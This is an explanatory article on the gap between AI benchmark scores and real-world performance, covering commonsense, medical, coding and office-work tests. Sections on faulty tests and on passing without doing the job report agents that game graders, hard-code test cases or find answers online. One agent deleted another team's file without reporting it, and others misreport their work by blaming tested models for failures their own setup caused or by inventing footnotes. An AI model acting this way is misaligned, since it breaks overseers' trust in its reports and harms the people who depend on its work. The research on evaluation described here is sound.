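Even the positive correlations might have nothing to do with common sense, since a generally better model tends to do better on most things. Gevers and Daelemans therefore predicted each score from the model's size, family and results on grammar, mathematics and science tests, then subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. None of the correlations remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models, this analysis could easily have missed a real link.

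They also tried to predict one model family's results from those of the other five. For False Beliefs, a formula without the commonsense scores did worse than guessing the average every time. With those scores, it accounted for 48% of the variation in accuracy. For TRIP, the share rose from 4% to 45%. For sarcasm and a test of emotional inference, the formula did worse than guessing the average even with the commonsense scores.

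Commonsense scores therefore help predict performance on some tasks, but a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which ones. Benchmarks of social reasoning, for example, did not reliably predict performance on social tasks better than the other commonsense benchmarks did. All eight tasks in the study were themselves short multiple-choice tests, some with fewer than 100 questions, so the results don't show how well a benchmark predicts performance at real work.

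There is still a good case for taking scores seriously, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This would be unlikely if each score depended only on the quirks of its own benchmark. In Gevers and Daelemans' data, the average correlation among the four original commonsense benchmarks was about 0.92. Psychologists developed the idea of general mental ability from a similar pattern in people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the pattern in models.

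What the benchmarks have in common may not be an ability in the human sense, though. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain a large set of test scores. When researchers apply it to language models, according to Kearns, they tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects the size of the model. He proposes a model in two steps, which is roughly:

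ability = effect of the model's size + whatever size doesn't explain

benchmark score = weight × ability + error

The weight is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability, and the error covers problems with the benchmark, such as wrong answers in its key. Kearns fitted this to scores from a public leaderboard of open models. It described the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for each method's complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks he had held back more accurately than an existing method based on the relation between size and performance.

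Kearns hopes that combining many flawed benchmarks can give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors will cancel out. This works only if the errors are independent. If developers train models towards all the popular mathematics benchmarks, or if every medical benchmark supplies details that a real patient would forget to mention, averaging the scores will not remove the error.

A strong correlation also shows only that a test ranks models correctly. If every model did exactly 40 percentage points worse with real users than on an exam, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a model that scored 90% on the exam would be right only half the time in use. Someone choosing between models could still rely on the ranking, but the correlation wouldn't justify a label such as "doctor-level", which is a claim about how good a model is.

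### Medical exams and members of the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. To find out whether this knowledge helps the public, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

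Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

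The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In another test, they replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

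People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of participants' conversations with the models, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the whole scenario. Participants often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

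Participants also couldn't reliably tell which of the conditions suggested by the models to keep. The models gave an average of 2.21 per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants ended up listing an average of 1.33.

The trial also directly tested what exam scores predict. Bean and colleagues found 236 questions about the same conditions in MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, which is roughly the human passing standard. But their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Results from simulated patients were also, at best, weakly related to those of real people. The trial covered only three models and ten scenarios, so it provides much less evidence than psychologists have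 for hiring.

The trial probably overstates the gap in one respect. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage, and the participants' lists were short. The participants were also not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully. The models also made mistakes without users involved. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right response only 56.3% of the time, and that choice matters more to a patient than the name of the disease.

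The three models date from 2024. Newer ones do better on medical questions but still struggle to judge how urgent a case is. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems. All three underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. The study used prepared questions, so it doesn't show whether people have become better at using the models.

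### Trials in clinics

Doctors ask about symptoms that patients might not mention. Google built its medical chatbot, AMIE, to take a medical history the same way, basing its questions on the patient's previous answers. In earlier tests with actors as patients, AMIE matched or outperformed primary care doctors.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Patients typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched over a video call and could step in. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's own doctor received the conversation and a summary.

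The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from patients' records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the overall quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money.

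The study didn't compare AMIE and the doctors on equal terms. The doctors could examine patients in person and see AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses. Those suggestions may also have influenced the patients' records. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. It had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

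The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, as Schaekermann (2026) announced on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

Two differences could explain why AMIE succeeded despite the failures in the Oxford trial. The Oxford participants had difficulty giving the model the information it needed and deciding what to do with its suggestions. AMIE's patients didn't have to do either, because AMIE asked for the information and a doctor decided what to do with the suggestions. AMIE also used a newer model, and no study has separated the effects of these two differences.

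Clinicians who use a model still have to decide which advice to follow. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. The model's treatment advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations made it into the final notes. In 118 records, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their original notes.

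*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 9,691 patients, between April and July 2025. The tool used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, one of the models from the Oxford trial. Its users were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As they typed their notes, the tool displayed green, yellow or red alerts with advice.

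The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms and unplanned emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

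Other results were more favourable. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. The same was true for the treatment plan. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, which may explain some of the improvement. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

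Clinicians in the trial often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice clinically unjustified.

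## Work that passes an automatic check and fails a professional's review

Programming is a good field for comparing test scores with professional judgement because a computer can check code by running it and an experienced developer can judge the same code by reading it. Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The developers in charge of a project, called maintainers, review each proposed change and either merge it or ask for revisions.

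### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that a human developer has already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. It also runs regression tests, which passed before and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken existing features. The model never sees the tests, and it solves the problem only if all of them pass.

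Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on gift cards. One test checks the total for a gift card purchase, and a regression test checks that the price of a book hasn't changed. A model could pass both tests with a change that copies the tax calculation into three files, or with one that breaks refunds, which neither test covers.

In one task described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning had several lines, the model sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to where warnings currently appear. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning will be saved. The project's maintainer counted this as a reason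 to reject the model's code.

### METR's first comparison

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how often such problems occur. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares algorithmic scoring, which uses tests, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole change is ready to merge. METR took 18 issues from its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. Maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

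Only four of those 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had an error in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. Apart from errors in the main function, these faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get the four passing changes ready to merge, about a third of the time it took to resolve an issue from scratch. A change can therefore fail review and still save work, although METR calls these estimates very rough. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and four changes are too few to give a reliable percentage.

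### Asking the maintainers

For a larger study in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest.

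METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being ready. Many of the refusals were therefore probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree on.

METR therefore treated 68% as full marks:

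adjusted score = share of changes accepted / 68%

If the maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

This adjustment is fair if maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

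After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests (standard error 2.7 points, so chance can't explain the gap). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may just have been strict.

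The maintainers could refuse a change for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for failing to resolve the issue. Poor quality includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. The other two problems are more serious, and tests are meant to catch them. Some of the newer models failed in milder ways. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were changes that passed the tests and had only quality problems.

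Overly strict reviewing doesn't seem to explain the result. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready, and the models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes when judged by tests, but reached that rate only on 8-minute tasks when judged by maintainers.

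The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The review was also artificial. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, which made their job harder, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

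The study gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

### What happens in real projects

Maintainers accept AI-written changes more often in practice. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* studied 33,596 changes that agents proposed to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that maintainers merged 71% of them.

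This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the developers who used these agents chose which jobs to give them and could discard a bad attempt or ask for revisions before anyone merged the code. Some were probably also approving changes to their own projects. The share of changes merged varied by agent, and was only 43% for GitHub's Copilot in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026).

Reviewers also let faulty work through. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Nine made no significant improvement or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 fixes, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. That is normal for tests of correctness, but it means they were no evidence that the software had become faster.

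Agents' own tests are often weak in other ways too. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80% had no explicit checks of the result or only weak ones. A maintainer who sees many passing tests may therefore trust a change more than the tests justify.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a change. A change that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets, with some counting for more than others. Tests check some requirements, and a language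 model judges others, such as readability.

The instructions are deliberately short, so the agent has to infer some requirements. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both.

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an October version with larger tasks and stricter requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are average scores, not acceptance rates. Because a change that clears every blocker can score at most 100%, Opus 5.5 must have cleared them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and possibly in many more.

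The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the original version but 13.4% on the hardest 50. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply day to day. In 80% of the tasks in the October version, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, which protects them from contamination but makes the requirements hard for outsiders to check.

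Some evidence also comes from outside ordinary programming. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject good work, in which case a score understates what a model can do. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

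In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

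OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If none of those were solvable, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Some of that score came from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then questioned models from three developers, including itself, and each model could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Memorization raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the score alone doesn't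 show whether it overstates or understates a model's ability.

These faults also affect METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, so the assumption was reasonable for the models in the study. It would be less safe for stronger models, because more of their failures may be on problems with faulty tests.

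In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that cover so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks.

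The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the rest can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

### Passing without doing the job

An agent can also pass by cheating. It may find the answer online, change the program that marks its work, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Developers often train models by rewarding results that pass an automatic check, which also rewards any shortcut that passes.

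In METR's 2025 comparison, several agents found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization runs the benchmark without network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix.

Cheating can raise a model's score considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models' attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from about 42% to 26%. Strict instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating but did not end it, and some models cheated more after being told not to.

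Agents also take shortcuts in more ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The job would have passed a check that measured only free space.

That example comes from a test by the AI security company Gray Swan, which began publishing the results in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from under 1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to over 60% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. Gray Swan counts crossing boundaries as cheating, as well as fooling a grader, so its rates aren't comparable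 with those from the cybersecurity study.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will cheat less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. More capable models were no more or less likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the institute's researchers suspect that the differences between models come from how developers train them.

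## Tests built from paid work

Tests made from work such as legal memos and advertisements rely on human graders or rubrics, because nobody can check that work by running it, as they can a program. OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product, to cover a wide range of office work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers banking, consulting and law. Epoch AI gives models its own staff's work for its Epoch Automation Reports.

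*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the first three tests in February 2026, when the best models scored about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A manager might have expected to hand over most office work or almost none, depending on whether they had seen only the GDPval score or only the Remote Labor Index score.

### Where the tasks come from

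For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and then prepare a quote from a pricing spreadsheet. In another, a government employee answers an email about a retirement savings plan. Most tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually an Office file. Professionals took an average of seven hours per task.

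The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. They cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs, plus five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

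The index includes only projects that people can judge by looking or listening, so design, video and audio work make up much of it. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project. A minority of very long projects raises that average, and the median is 11.5 hours, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) notes.

Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents. Experts needed about two hours per task. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer, and the rest call for a file. Part of the difficulty is that each task comes with a file system containing duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. For example, an agent may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the European Union's data protection law, when the folders also contain privacy laws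 from elsewhere and an unrelated client's files.

Tasks taken from real projects are more convincing than invented ones, because a client paid for the result. An expert who invents a task may leave out the awkward parts without noticing. APEX-Agents may have the opposite problem, since its designers used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this had made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work in the professions the benchmark covers.

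### Who judges the work

In GDPval, experts compare a professional's work with the AI's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% combines wins in 60% of comparisons and ties in 14%. Graders for the Remote Labor Index judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The index's automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard, so it is similar to GDPval's wins and ties added together.

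Human professionals would score below 100% on either test. On GDPval, two equally good professionals should win equally often. With ties in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43% and score 57%, because GDPval counts ties along with wins. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was therefore well above parity with the professionals on those tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, though a reasonable client might accept most of the second one's work.

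In APEX-Agents, a language model checks each answer against a rubric of separate facts, with no human work for comparison. Rubric grading seems reasonable for written answers with definite contents, such as a valuation or a legal conclusion, but a 30% rubric score doesn't mean the same as 30% in a comparison with people.

Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work of four older agents, matching the human graders. But it passed far more of the newer models' work than human graders did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

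For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right software, which AI models are still weak at operating. As the agents' work gets better on the surface, an automated judge may have more trouble finding its flaws.

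Human graders can also be misled by appearances. Brand and Burnham point out that neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index gives much detail on how it helps graders think like a paying customer. A customer who uses a spreadsheet for a month will find faults that a grader might miss in a short inspection.

### Why the scores differed so much

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
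| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Output | Mostly documents and spreadsheets | Mostly written answers | Mostly designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Grader | Experts, comparing with human work | Language model with a rubric | People, comparing with human work |
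| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't explain the order of the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models did much worse on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the freelancer had taken and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they have trouble transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

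The type of output better explains the 4%. Models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and a client who orders an animation can't use a written description instead. In GDPval, most of the outputs are documents, which language models are good at producing, and the model either receives all the necessary files or can find the information online.

APEX-Agents also requires mainly text, so its lower score must have other causes. The agent has to work out which files matter, and a mistake there can invalidate an otherwise sound analysis. The designers also chose tasks for their difficulty, and grading against a rubric may be stricter than comparing the output with the work of a professional, who also makes mistakes. The three tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affects the scores.

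### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly since February. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

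The November score is for the model at its high effort setting and comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. According to 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and 16.1% was the model's success rate on those 218. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240, so its graders probably assessed the remaining projects later.

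Small differences on this index could easily be due to chance, such as Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 in July. Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is much harder to attribute to chance, and so is the rise since then.

Part of the increase may come from better scaffolds. A test under-elicits a model when the setup prevents the model from showing what it can do. In the first round, the index's own scaffolds gave each model one hour per project and little of the relevant software. One scaffold was a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the models had to use less capable substitutes. Another steered models towards the video generator Veo 3, which often garbled written words, so a model's score for an advertisement depended partly on how well Veo rendered text.

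By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents much more to work with. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the coding agents that the companies sell, and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when a project needed one, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent opened the finished files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back for revision until it accepted the result or the money ran out. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

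None of the models in the July round had been tested in the old setup, so the new setup's contribution is unknown, but the scores allow a rough estimate. Fable 5 beat the February record by 11.7 percentage points, and Opus 4.8, which ran in the same kind of scaffold, beat it by 4.2. If the scaffold alone produced those 4.2 points and helped Fable 5 equally, it would explain a little over a third of Fable 5's gain. The rest would be due to the model and its larger budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Fable 5 also costs more to run, so the extra money didn't buy three times as much work. But a stronger model may make better use of a critic's comments, in which case subtraction can't separate the effects of the model and the scaffold.

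An earlier improvement to the scaffolds, which added more software and extended the time limit, had little effect by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with these changes. Better tools seem to help most once a model is good enough to use them.

The APEX-Agents scaffold, the software around the model, may also hold models back. It offers 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard Python software that models already know how to use. The agent has to learn the new commands and decide which tools to keep available. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better in a plain coding agent. If they are right, the scaffold accounts for some of the gap between 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval.

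A simple calculation shows what the rise could mean for a client. Clients originally paid an average of $600 for the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Suppose a client tries an agent first, at a cost of $150, and hires a freelancer if the agent fails:

expected cost = $150 + (1 − automation rate) × $600

The client's average cost is less than $600 only if the automation rate is above 25%. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the client would pay about $655 on average and would do better to hire the freelancer immediately. At 41.3%, the average cost would be about $502. The $150 was the most that Fable 5 could spend on a project in July, so many attempts would cost less, and Fable 5.2 may have a different price. But the client also has to check every result for failures, which would cancel the saving at 41.3% if it took more than $98 worth of the client's time.

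### An employer's own work

GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval by early 2026, but AI's effects on the economy were still small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this gap to benchmark designers' preference for tidy tasks that are quick to grade.

Anson Ho, the article's author, therefore tried to automate three parts of his own job. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive website about an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the copy's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, he still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and Epoch's website, which is dull work that takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent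 that operates a web browser, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get the AI to do each task, so a more persistent user might have had better results. He estimated that AI had at most a 10% chance of managing any one of the three tasks by the end of 2026.

The Epoch Automation Reports turned this experiment into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own Google account and no human help. Epoch scored the results with rubrics based on what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

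Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each with an average of 65%. They were better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work such as planning an experiment or interpreting its results. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but its chart was so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's human designer made a simple one.

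### Why 65% is still a rejected task

A score of 65% is usually enough to pass an exam, but at work the missing 35% may include whatever made the task worth doing. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a small pilot experiment. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

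A report like that can be clearly written, contain every table the rubric requires, and still mislead its readers. The error is hard to find because someone has to look through the individual runs to see why they failed. An employee who made the same mistake would have to repeat the experiment.

Average scores also don't show how rarely a piece of work is right in every respect. Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score would be 95%, but it would meet all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster, so flawless work is more common than this, and an employer may overlook a small fault. Even so, a model needs a very high average before an employer can stop checking its work.

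Models may be meeting the easy requirements first, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In Epoch's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that somebody could carry out.

Unacceptable work can still save time if it is quicker to repair than to redo. METR's reviewers thought this was true of the code they examined in 2025, while Ho would have preferred to rewrite his article. The score alone doesn't show whether repair is quicker, because one wrong assumption at the start of a report may take longer to fix than ten badly formatted tables at the end.

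Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A small improvement in a model can therefore sharply increase its value to an employer if it makes the model good enough to take over a task. Removing such tasks also keeps the average score down, so the 65% excludes a task the model can usually do. If Epoch keeps removing them, its scores may stay well below 100% even as its staff hand over more of their work.

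None of the six models in Hong's November round met Epoch's standard, not even Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index that month. The results are compatible because the index gives an agent credit for each project it completes well, even if its work falls short on most of the others, as Fable 5.2's did. An employer needs to be able to rely on the next project being good too.

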